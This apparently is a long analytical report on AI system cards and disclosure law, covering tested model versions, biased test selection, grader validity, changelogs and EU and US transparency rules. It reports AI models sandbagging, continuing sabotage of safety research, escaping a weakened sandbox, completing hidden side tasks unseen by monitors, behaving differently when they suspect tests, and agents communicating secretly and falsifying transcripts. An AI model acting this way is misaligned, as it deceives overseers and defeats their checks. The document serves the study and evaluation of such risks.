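Besides the released model, a developer may test snapshots from earlier in training or variants such as the helpful-only version of Opus 5. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic sets a default: results come from the final snapshot, with safeguards, unless it specifies otherwise. Much of the evidence about hidden problems comes from other versions:

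| Evidence | Version |
|---|---|
| Sandbagging review, 500 transcripts on chemical and biological tasks | Helpful-only snapshot |
| Sandbagging review, 200 transcripts on cybersecurity | Final model |
| Sandbagging review, 150 transcripts on AI research tasks | Near-final snapshot |
| Analysis of activations | Earlier training snapshot |
| Sabotage tests by the UK AI Security Institute | Pre-release snapshot, without external safety classifiers |

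Sometimes a different version is the right one to test. The sandbagging review checks whether the capability scores can be trusted, so it has to cover the version that produced them, which for the chemical and biological tests was the helpful-only model. The review flagged the sixteen transcripts in which Opus 5 declined to cheat, along with two odder ones. In one, the model left possible limitations and fixes out of its answer. In the other, it described one approach and then used a different one.

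The mismatch is more serious for the analysis of activations. Anthropic included this analysis so that its assessment would not rely only on what the model writes. But training continued after the snapshot and could have removed the tendencies the investigator found or introduced new ones. The investigator also mostly read transcripts that other monitors had flagged. The analysis therefore supports a claim such as "an earlier version of Opus 5 sometimes represented its own statements as fabrications". To estimate how often the released model does this, Anthropic would have to repeat the analysis on the final snapshot with a random sample of transcripts.

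The UK AI Security Institute's comparison has a smaller mismatch, because the institute tested a pre-release snapshot of Opus 5 but reran its tests on the released versions of the older models. Mythos 5 continued sabotage far more often than Opus 5, and late changes in training are unlikely to explain that whole gap. But they could matter for the much smaller gap between Opus 5 (0.1% of runs) and Opus 4.8 (0.8%).

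Testers may also receive a more capable model than the one released. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi reports that METR tested an early version of the underlying model that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. For a capability test, this errs on the side of caution. METR's results are a less clear guide to the released model's propensities, because training that changes a model's abilities can also change its behaviour.

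Safeguards also make test results harder to interpret. OpenAI tested Astra on harmful requests and jailbreaks without the product's additional safeguards, to check that the model was safe enough by itself, so the product should do better. Anthropic ran its automated audit of Opus 5 both with and without safeguards. In the version with safeguards, as in the product, safety classifiers could block a conversation or pass it to Opus 4.8. Results from that version describe what customers receive, but some of the safe behaviour may come from Opus 4.8.

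### How the choice of test cases favours the newest model

OpenAI drew many of Astra's test cases from the failures of earlier models. It built one set of difficult conversations around cases that existing models did not yet handle well. It produced a set of jailbreaks by using automated attackers to break earlier GPT models.

Selecting prompts this way makes a new model look better even if nothing has improved. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on 5% of a large pool of prompts, and their failures are independent. If the tester keeps only the prompts on which the older model failed, the older model will fail on 100% of them and the newer one on 5%, so the newer model will seem twenty times more robust.

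OpenAI points out that the older models' low scores on the jailbreaks are to be expected and don't represent ordinary use. It also ran a second test with attackers that change their strategy based on the model's answers. This comparison is fairer because the attackers can look for Astra's own weaknesses, and Astra again did better than earlier models. So Astra is probably more robust than its predecessors, though the fixed set of prompts exaggerates the improvement.

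Scores are even harder to compare between cards, because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and datasets over time. It warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones. Even the Astra card's figures for older models may come from later versions than those OpenAI tested at launch. A reader can compare Astra with Sol within the card, but can't safely infer a trend from scores in different cards.

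### When the card leaves out the strongest configuration

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day in March 2026, but the *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names only the Thinking model. In *the current sota model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) complained that Pro was probably the best system in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, yet OpenAI had published no safety tests of it. They had noticed the gap by accident, after spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro scored much higher than they expected, and they found no published safety results to compare it with.

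Readers of the post pointed out that Pro is probably not a separate model. The GPT-5 card supports this, since OpenAI describes GPT-5's Pro version there as the Thinking model in a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". Roughly, the system makes several attempts at a problem at once and selects or combines the results. Mahajan and his co-author corrected their post but still recommended that a small independent team test such systems soon after release.

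OpenAI did not reply in the discussion, but it gives its reasoning in the later card for GPT-5.5. There OpenAI writes that it generally treats the model's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately where the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This is a reasonable rule for propensities, since the same parameters produce every attempt. It is weaker for capabilities. If a model solves a task with probability *p* in one attempt, and the system makes *n* independent attempts and always recognises a correct one, it will succeed with probability

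1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 10% and *n* = 8, the chance that at least one independent attempt succeeds is 57%. A real system gains less, because its attempts tend to fail in similar ways and it may select the wrong answer. But a system tested on single attempts could still score safely below a capability threshold that it would cross in the Pro setting.

OpenAI has acted on this concern before. GPT-5 was close to the company's threshold for high biological capability, so OpenAI also ran its biological tests on the Pro setting. Readers cannot judge from the Thinking card whether GPT-5.4 Pro also needed separate tests. A commenter on the post quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who had made the same objection when OpenAI released o3-pro without its own card. Brundage thought a company that skips a full assessment because it expects similar results should say so, which would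 take a sentence or two. Mahajan and his co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards.

Developers often document newer products in additions to older cards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra and an October update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI has also added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. This saves repetition, but an always-on agent works in very different conditions from a model in a chat window. Each addition needs to make clear which of the original results OpenAI expects to carry over and which it has retested.

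### What outsiders can check

Even when a card identifies the tested version exactly, outsiders may be unable to repeat the test. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal software or proprietary methods, and others need very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't select.

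Simula found similar practices across the industry. It rated Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for comparing its models with competitors' and for disclosing contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions or answers during training. But it made two criticisms specific to Anthropic. The company had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, and it had added a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. With such a safeguard, a benchmark score might not reflect the answers the librarian gets, and she could not easily tell.

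Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reported several declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The UK AI Security Institute had found the model about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. The model had also become less resistant to prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, and worse at handling self-harm risks. Simula found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 reported comparable declines.

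The institute's figures in the later Opus 5 card confirm the decline on safety research. When testers gave the models a prepared transcript in which sabotage was already under way, Mythos 5 continued it 13.6% of the time, compared with 1.7% for Mythos Preview. These figures don't show that Mythos 5 would start sabotaging research on its own. Simula's summary could mislead readers because it describes the behaviour as the model actively working against attempts to test it. The decline still deserved a prominent place in the card, since agents often take over work from one another.

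A short card also gives outsiders little to evaluate. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi called OpenAI's card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones. A long card gives critics more to object to, so the number of published complaints about a developer is a poor guide to how much it conceals. Most objections to Anthropic's verdicts start from evidence Anthropic itself published.

External testing is a partial substitute for reproduction. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations itself, but it printed the UK AI Security Institute's findings verbatim, including the institute's doubts about them, which a summary by Anthropic might have dropped or softened. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as pre-release testers. It also announces broader alignment tests, with longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Impossible tasks are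 a sensible addition after the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents' messages dealt mostly with unsolved exercises. Anthropic says the broader testing "still has limits".

### Whether the tests measure what they are meant to

A reproducible result can still mislead if the test has poor construct validity, meaning that it poorly measures the property it is supposed to measure. A test of "honesty" has this problem if a model can score well by recognising the test, or if the grader can't tell an honest answer from a plausible one.

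According to the Opus 4.8 card, published in May 2026, Anthropic used the preceding model, Opus 4.7, to summarise training transcripts and to score how closely Opus 4.8 followed the company's published values. A helpful-only variant of Opus 4.7 was one of two models that conducted the automated audit. Using models as judges allows thousands of audit sessions, more than people could conduct in the time available. But Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 come from the same family, and if training has taught both to overlook the same fault, the judge will pass answers that contain it.

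Anthropic acknowledged that the judge's biases might affect the scores. It checked whether the judge scored work more favourably when told that Claude had written it, and concluded that this was not a large influence. That check tests for favouritism, but it would not detect a blind spot that the judge shares with the model it grades, because the judge would miss the fault whoever it thought had written the work. Having people, or models from other developers, regrade a sample would be a better test.

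The Opus 4.8 card also gives two very different measurements of how often the model thought about a grader. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated in writing about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. An NLA, a tool that describes activations in text, found some awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes and exploitative awareness in about 0.5%. The 0.5% includes cases that Anthropic considers harmless and depends on how Anthropic worded its instructions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.1%. Still, if the NLA descriptions are roughly right, written reasoning reveals only a minority of such cases. If they are mostly wrong, Anthropic can't use them to fill in what the written reasoning leaves out. Other researchers have found false claims in NLA descriptions, which makes it difficult to decide between these possibilities.

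OpenAI has a similar problem with the test it based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking exercises and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. A model that attacked one of these targets would be trying to get around the exercise instead of solving it. Without the product's safeguards, Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of the tests and Astra tried in none.

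The fall from 56% to zero could mean that Astra has learned to respect boundaries, or that it recognised the bait. It supports the claim that Astra is "better aligned" only to the extent that the first explanation is correct. Tests that don't look like traps would help to distinguish the two explanations. In the simulated coding work, which is closer to ordinary use, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, a much smaller improvement. The tests measure different behaviour in different settings, so the contrast doesn't prove that Astra recognised the bait, but the coding result is probably the safer guide to ordinary coding work.

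### When uncertainty changes the verdict

Anthropic assessed the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low, partly by comparing it with an older model, Fable 5, whose risk it had already assessed as very low. Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning properties. This is an efficient way to evaluate a series of similar models, but any error in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

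Anthropic soon revised the underlying assessment, rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

In the September card, Anthropic kept the revised risk rating of "low" for Opus 5.5, even though the model achieved the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. This is a good sign, because it suggests that the rating doesn't simply follow the audit scores. But "very low" and "low" aren't probabilities, so a reader can't tell how much Anthropic's estimate changed or what would change it again.

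According to Help Net Security, Anthropic acknowledged that the 5.2 models, released in November, were harder to predict because they often suspected they were being tested. It still kept its risk rating at low, based on other evidence including monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external tests and interpretability research.

One of Anthropic's own results shows why the suspicion matters. The company gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping from it. The table shows how often each model used credentials or files from outside:

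| Model | Scenarios in which it used them |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The model with the lowest rate is one of the two that voiced the most suspicion, so it may have behaved well because it recognised a test. But Opus 5.5 did almost as well while voicing less suspicion overall, so suspicion is unlikely to be the whole explanation unless Opus 5.5 had suspicions it did not voice.

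Anthropic handles uncertainty differently for chemical and biological weapons. It writes in the Opus 5 card that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model can significantly help people with basic training make known types of weapon. Because it can't rule this out, it treats the model as if it had that ability and applies the corresponding safeguards, so it doesn't have to settle the question before the release.

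Zvi argues that Anthropic should have been equally cautious about AI research. One of the company's thresholds concerns AI development speeding up dramatically, and in the Opus 5.5 card Anthropic reports that its internal measures don't show a sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. According to Zvi, METR estimated shortly before the 5.2 release that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. He concludes that Anthropic can't confidently say the threshold hasn't been crossed.

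In Anthropic's favour, METR's central estimate is 1.9, slightly below 2, and it refers to a newer internal model instead of Mythos 5.2. But Zvi considers the two models reasonably close in ability, and the estimate's range reaches 3, so it does not rule out a factor of 2. If Anthropic applied the rule it uses for known weapons, it would treat this threshold as crossed until it had better evidence. It might reply that a false alarm would have different consequences here, since extra safeguards on biology questions affect few users, whereas restrictions on internal research would affect its own work. Readers could judge that argument better if Anthropic made it separately from the estimate.

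Zvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 stays below the higher threshold for novel weapons, but he would like to know what result would have crossed it. In one exercise, expert teams used the model on a difficult problem involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken fifteen working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Unless a developer fixes a limit in advance, it can decide after each test which of these conflicting figures matters more.

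Anthropic is more explicit about what would undermine its alignment assessment as a whole. It tests whether Opus 5 can complete a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious, and writes that if a model became too good at this, the company could no longer trust its behavioural evidence or its monitoring. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, Opus 5 succeeded about 4% to 5% of the time, moderately more often than earlier Opus models but much less often than Mythos Preview. In a second test, with realistic software environments, it succeeded less than 1% of the time. In that section, Anthropic does not state how high these rates could rise before the evidence stopped being trustworthy, so readers cannot tell how close Opus 5 is to that point.

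### What changelogs achieve

Verdicts and figures can change after publication, and both companies now list many of these changes at the front of their cards. Readers who relied on a figure may learn from the list that it was wrong. They can also see which mistakes a developer tends to make.

OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, the day it began releasing the model, and revised the alignment section six days later. It explained which tests it had built after training, and how the test with tempting targets related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident. The link to training matters because a model that has trained on similar tasks may do well on a test without having learned a general lesson. OpenAI also expanded its discussion of the limitations and wrote that readers should interpret the absence of observed failures alongside the remaining failures, the signs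 of evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

These additions left the test scores unchanged but affected what a reader could reasonably conclude from them. A customer who read on the card's first day that Astra had never attacked a tempting target would have had less reason to hesitate than one who read the card a week later. The September 9 changes also made it clearer that OpenAI counts reasoning about grading or monitoring only when Astra writes it down. OpenAI also removed a chart comparing models on an earlier version of this measure, to reduce confusion. Removing the chart was right if it was misleading, but the changelog doesn't reproduce it, so later readers can't see what it suggested.

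On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it had misconfigured the earlier tests. It also added results for updated versions of some alignment tests. The HealthBench entry gives neither the old scores nor the new ones, so a reader needs a saved copy of the earlier card to find out how large the error was.

When Anthropic corrects a system card, it often prints the old and new wording together. Some corrections are trivial, such as changing a score for Opus 4.6 from 70.7% to 70.6%. A correction to the Opus 4.8 card matters more because it replaces "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget". The score stays the same, but a model with no token limit has a considerable advantage over one that must stop at a million tokens, so anyone who had compared the result with another model's would have misjudged it.

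The changelog for Opus 4.5 includes an even more important correction. Anthropic had stated that it trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles, but it had also used material from the public test set. The company also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores from a semi-private set that it had not trained on. No outsider could have found the error in the training description from the model's answers alone. The public learned of it because somebody at Anthropic noticed it and the company published the correction, so any errors that nobody has noticed would be missing from the changelog.

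A small change in wording can also change what a developer seems to have promised. The first version of the Opus 4.6 card described a commitment covering "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". Four days after its first round of corrections to the card, Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models", explaining that the new wording matched the commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. The promise had not changed, but the corrected description is narrower and depends on which models Anthropic counts as frontier.

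## What does the law require developers to disclose?

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves how much of their system cards to spend on doubts and corrections, but the law now requires some of the content. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025 and California's SB 53 to frontier models since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The laws differ most in who gets to read what the developer writes:

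| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Technical documentation | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report, plus a yearly audit from 2028 |
| Main readers | Regulators, and companies that build on the model | The public | The public | The public |
| Must it state limits? | In part | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not expressly |
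| Rule on misleading statements | Fines for misleading the Commission | Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Same ban | Same ban |

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 also covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

### Documents for regulators in the European Union

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the documents that every developer of a general-purpose model must write. Developers must give technical documentation to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, but only on request. They must give a second set of documents to companies that build the model into their own products, and publish a summary of the content used for training. If the librarian's library buys a search tool based on a frontier model, the tool's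 maker is entitled to the second set of documents, but the library is not.

Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. In the 2024 text published by the Council of the European Union, these include the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data and computing power. If a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the developer must also describe its adversarial tests and report its evaluation results, along with its criteria, metrics and "the methodology on the identification of limitations".

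That last phrase requires the developer to explain how it looked for limitations, but does not clearly require it to say what the search could have missed. The annex provides for only one unknown quantity, the model's energy consumption, which the developer may estimate from the computing power it used.

The rule for companies that build on the model is more promising, because Article 53 requires developers to give them documents that provide "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. But the minimum list in Annex XII has no entry for test results or known failures, and the closest it comes to a limitation is the maximum input size. A developer that supplied only the listed items would probably fall short of a "good understanding", but the Act lets the developer decide which limitations to mention.

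Article 53 also allows the Commission to prescribe measurement methods, in particular for computing power and energy, so that documents are comparable and verifiable. Developers can measure these two quantities fairly easily, but readers have much more trouble comparing test results.

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to report serious incidents, according to RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* notes that any information the authorities obtain this way is confidential.

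Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Sidley's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Developers that do not follow it must show that they comply by other adequate means. The Code includes a Model Documentation Form, which turns the annexes into a questionnaire and marks which answers are for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model.

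For models with systemic risk, the Code also requires a safety and security Model Report. The developer must justify in it why the remaining risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Its judgement must include a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the possibility that its tests did not bring out the model's full capability. Of the documents under these four regimes, this report is the closest to a required statement of uncertainty. However, the full report goes to the AI Office, and the developer publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

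The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but the Act has no matching rule for what a developer tells the public in a system card.

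### Public reports in California and New York

SB 53 relies much more on publication. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When these developers release a new model, they must publish a transparency report, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this counts as a transparency report.

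The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A developer could therefore comply without mentioning invented citations, and most of what the librarian would look for in a system card is there because the developer chose to include it.

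Even for catastrophic risk, the law does not list limitations or uncertainty among the required contents. It instead pressures developers to disclose doubts by banning any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable given what the developer knew and could have known.

Suppose a developer writes that its model can't significantly help anyone make a biological weapon, and this turns out to be wrong. If the developer had tested the model carefully and reported the results fairly, the exemption should protect it. But if the developer knew that the model had recognised most of the tests as tests, and left this out, its statement would be much harder to defend as reasonable, even if every published figure were correct. On this reading, the ban indirectly requires developers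 to disclose serious doubts about a safety claim. The statute does not define "misleading", so the courts would have to decide whether the ban goes that far.

The ban is easiest to apply to precise claims. A prosecutor could check a statement that a model failed every task in a test, but would struggle to prove that a risk rated "very low" should have been rated "low". A developer who wants to avoid liability may therefore prefer vague claims, which are the least useful to readers.

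The penalties are also modest. A California State Assembly analysis lists the good-faith exemption among the bill's amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The enacted law allows up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of revenue, compared with 3% under the AI Act. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the law's civil penalty applies only to large ones.

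New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) copies California's transparency report requirement, its ban on misleading statements and the exemption almost word for word. Repeat violations carry higher penalties, up to $3 million each. The more important difference is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. New York might therefore not need another law to require developers to state the limits of their tests.

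In both states, developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Only regulators receive the regular summaries of catastrophic risk from models the developers use internally. Regulators also receive the incident reports, which the public can't obtain through records requests in California (CalMatters, 2025).

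### What an auditor in Illinois could find

Under all of these rules, developers describe their own models. Illinois adds what Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls independent verification. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the first in the United States to require yearly third-party compliance audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and most of its provisions take effect in January 2027 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

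The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". From 2028, it also requires large developers to hire an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the published documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit, and reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law and on any material deviations. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and a summary within 30 days of receiving it.

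Such an auditor could compare a system card with the developer's own records. This should reveal whether the company had left an unfavourable assessment of biological risk out of its summary or claimed to have run a test that it never ran, neither of which outsiders can check today.

But the auditor examines compliance, and the bill does not require anyone to repeat the tests or judge whether they measure what they should. For example, an auditor could check the published rates from OpenAI's test with tempting targets against the logs, but could not tell whether Astra had recognised the targets as bait.

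### Does any law require an explanation of the model's internals?

None of the four laws requires a developer to explain how its model reaches its answers. Annex XI comes closest, requiring the developer to describe what the model is optimised for and, where applicable, "the relevance of the different parameters". This phrase more plausibly refers to settings that engineers chose than to the model's learned parameters, because it appears in a passage about design specifications and the reasons for design choices. Read literally, it would require an account of what each of perhaps trillions of parameters does, which nobody could write.

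Another item in the annex requires a description of the system's architecture "explaining how software components build or feed into each other". Engineers can provide this because they wrote the components. The description would show, for instance, that Fable passes a blocked request to another model, but not how either model recognises a dangerous request. The Commission can also request access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it, but its experts would get the same unlabelled numbers that the developer has.

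The American laws don't list interpretability among the required contents. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight when the company uses it internally. A developer could use probes or a natural language autoencoder for this, but it could also rely entirely on behavioural tests.

Requiring a full explanation would make little sense, because no developer can give one. Regulators would have to either ban every frontier model or accept explanations they couldn't check. They could more easily require developers to report which important behaviours they had tried and failed to explain, but none of these laws does so.

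### When the tests become unreliable

Because the laws rely so heavily on tests, they may become less effective as testing becomes less reliable. Goemans and colleagues make a version of this argument about "model-level governance", their term for measures based on what a particular model can do. They name the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act among regulations that focus on decisions about developing and deploying models. Such measures work less well when developers can't bring out a model's capabilities before release or mitigate the dangers they find, or when the harm from a missed capability grows.

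Goemans and colleagues focus on the first problem. They expect that as systems get more of their ability from outside the model, testing before release will miss more. In one of their examples, a new way of using extra computation for each answer let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

The American laws are poorly suited to gains that come from using more computation per answer. They count the computing power used in training, including later fine-tuning, but not the computing power used to answer questions. A developer must publish a new transparency report only for a new model or a "substantially modified" one, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI could argue that GPT-5.4 Pro needed no report of its own, since it is probably the same model with more computation per answer.

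The argument by Goemans and colleagues concerns capabilities, but it can be extended to models that recognise tests. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests of Opus 5 arguably met this standard, but the institute still could not be confident that the results represented behaviour in deployment. A developer could therefore meet the legal standard without knowing how its model behaves in use.

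One reply is that developers must still report incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, however poor their tests are. SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public safety. An employee who knew that a reassuring result came from a bad test could report it.

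The reply is convincing when applied to the ban on misleading statements. As developers learn more about the weaknesses of their tests, publishing a favourable result without mentioning those weaknesses becomes less reasonable, so the ban should require more candour over time.

It works less well for incidents. California, New York and the Illinois bill define four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This fourth kind excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

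The attack on Hugging Face could probably qualify only as the fourth kind. The agents communicated secretly and falsified parts of some transcripts, which might count as deception. The exclusion for evaluations might not apply, because OpenAI had designed the exercises to measure hacking ability. But someone would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Even this attack is therefore not clearly reportable under these definitions.

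Developers also have to notice an incident before they can report it. California gives them 15 days from when they discover it, and New York gives them 72 hours from when they have reason to believe one has occurred. If a model's reasoning becomes less informative, as Astra's did, its developer may discover fewer incidents of deception, and the reporting deadline never starts for the ones it misses.

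Goemans and colleagues would keep model-level rules but add other measures, such as continued testing after release and rules for the organisations behind the models, though they acknowledge that rules for organisations can become a formality. They also suggest that developers issue detailed model cards explaining the purpose and limitations of the tests, to help companies that build on their models. Article 53 already sets a similar standard for the documents those companies receive in private. None of the four laws sets such a standard for public system cards.

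## How can a model card state known and unknown properties honestly?

No law yet specifies how developers must describe the limits of their tests in a public system card, so they choose their own wording. "The model does not invent citations" and "the model invented no citations in our test" can be based on the same evidence, but a librarian would trust the model far more after reading the first.

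### Four kinds of claim

A developer can sort the claims in a model card by how it knows them. A measured claim describes what one version of the model did on one set of inputs. An inferred claim applies such a result to other inputs or another version, or gives a cause for it, so it also depends on an assumption. The card can also list the properties that the developer could have tested but didn't, and separately those that no known test can measure reliably.

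For the librarian's problem, a card might contain these entries (the figures are invented):

| Kind of claim | Honest wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | "The released version invented a citation in 4 of 1,000 requests from one university library (95% interval 0.1% to 1.0%)." | "The model rarely invents citations." |
| Inferred | "We expect a similar rate at other university libraries if their readers ask similar questions." | "The model is suitable for library research." |
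| Not tested | "We have not tested requests in languages other than English." | "We know of no problems in other languages." |
| Not testable with present methods | "We can't tell whether the model is more careful when it suspects a test but doesn't write this down. As of December 2026, no method detects such suspicions reliably." | "We found no sign that the model behaves differently in tests." |

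Model cards should avoid misleading wording even when it is true. For example, a developer who has never tried the model in Polish can truthfully write, "We know of no problems in Polish."

Changing one verb can turn a measurement into an inference. The UK AI Security Institute measured how often Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test. If Anthropic had written that Opus 5 "suspected" a test that often, it would have been assuming that the model mentions every suspicion, which the institute doubts. Inferences still belong in a model card, because the librarian wants to know how the model will behave in her own library rather than the one in the test. But she can judge an inference only if the developer states the assumption alongside it. If the developer assumed that her library resembles the one in the test, and her readers are mostly medieval historians, she may see at once that the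 assumption is wrong.

Claims based on measurements can also mislead if the developer doesn't say which inputs it used. In *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They counted how often the texts contained stereotyped keywords, and took 5% as the rate that a typical audit would flag. The model exceeded 5% for all four groups when asked to continue a story, but for none when asked to write a personnel memo. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the model, each correct for the prompts they used. Vladimirova and colleagues want developers to list the kinds of prompt they used and to say whether they counted or excluded refusals.

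A list of untested properties can't be complete. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes an internal trial of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new ones. No card could have listed those failures as untested, since nobody had thought of them. But a developer can state how far its tests went, such as the longest task, the largest number of agents working together and the languages covered. If the longest test took an hour and a customer plans to let an agent run for a week, the customer can see that the tests didn't cover this use, even if the card doesn't list it as untested.

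The label "not testable" needs a reason and a date, or developers could use it to excuse skipping tests they found too expensive. Repeating the analysis of Opus 5's activations on the released version would be laborious, but Anthropic could do it, so that analysis belongs under "not tested". OpenAI had a better reason to call covert sandbagging untestable, because its experiment with Astra had exposed the weakness of its own test. Such evidence is the best support a developer can give for that label.

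A developer should replace a claim such as "this model never invents a citation" with a rate measured in tests, because tests can refute the claim but never prove it.

### What existing proposals ask developers to report

Researchers and developers have proposed several ways of reporting test results and the conclusions drawn from them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and wrote a 28-item checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Dhar and colleagues designed EvalCards, which are short tables of results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a separate system in which software collects results that others have published. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases, which come from older safety-critical industries, as structured, defensible arguments that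 a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer can also hire an outside auditor, who states how thorough the audit was.

| Proposal | What the developer provides | How a reader learns of a gap |
|---|---|---|
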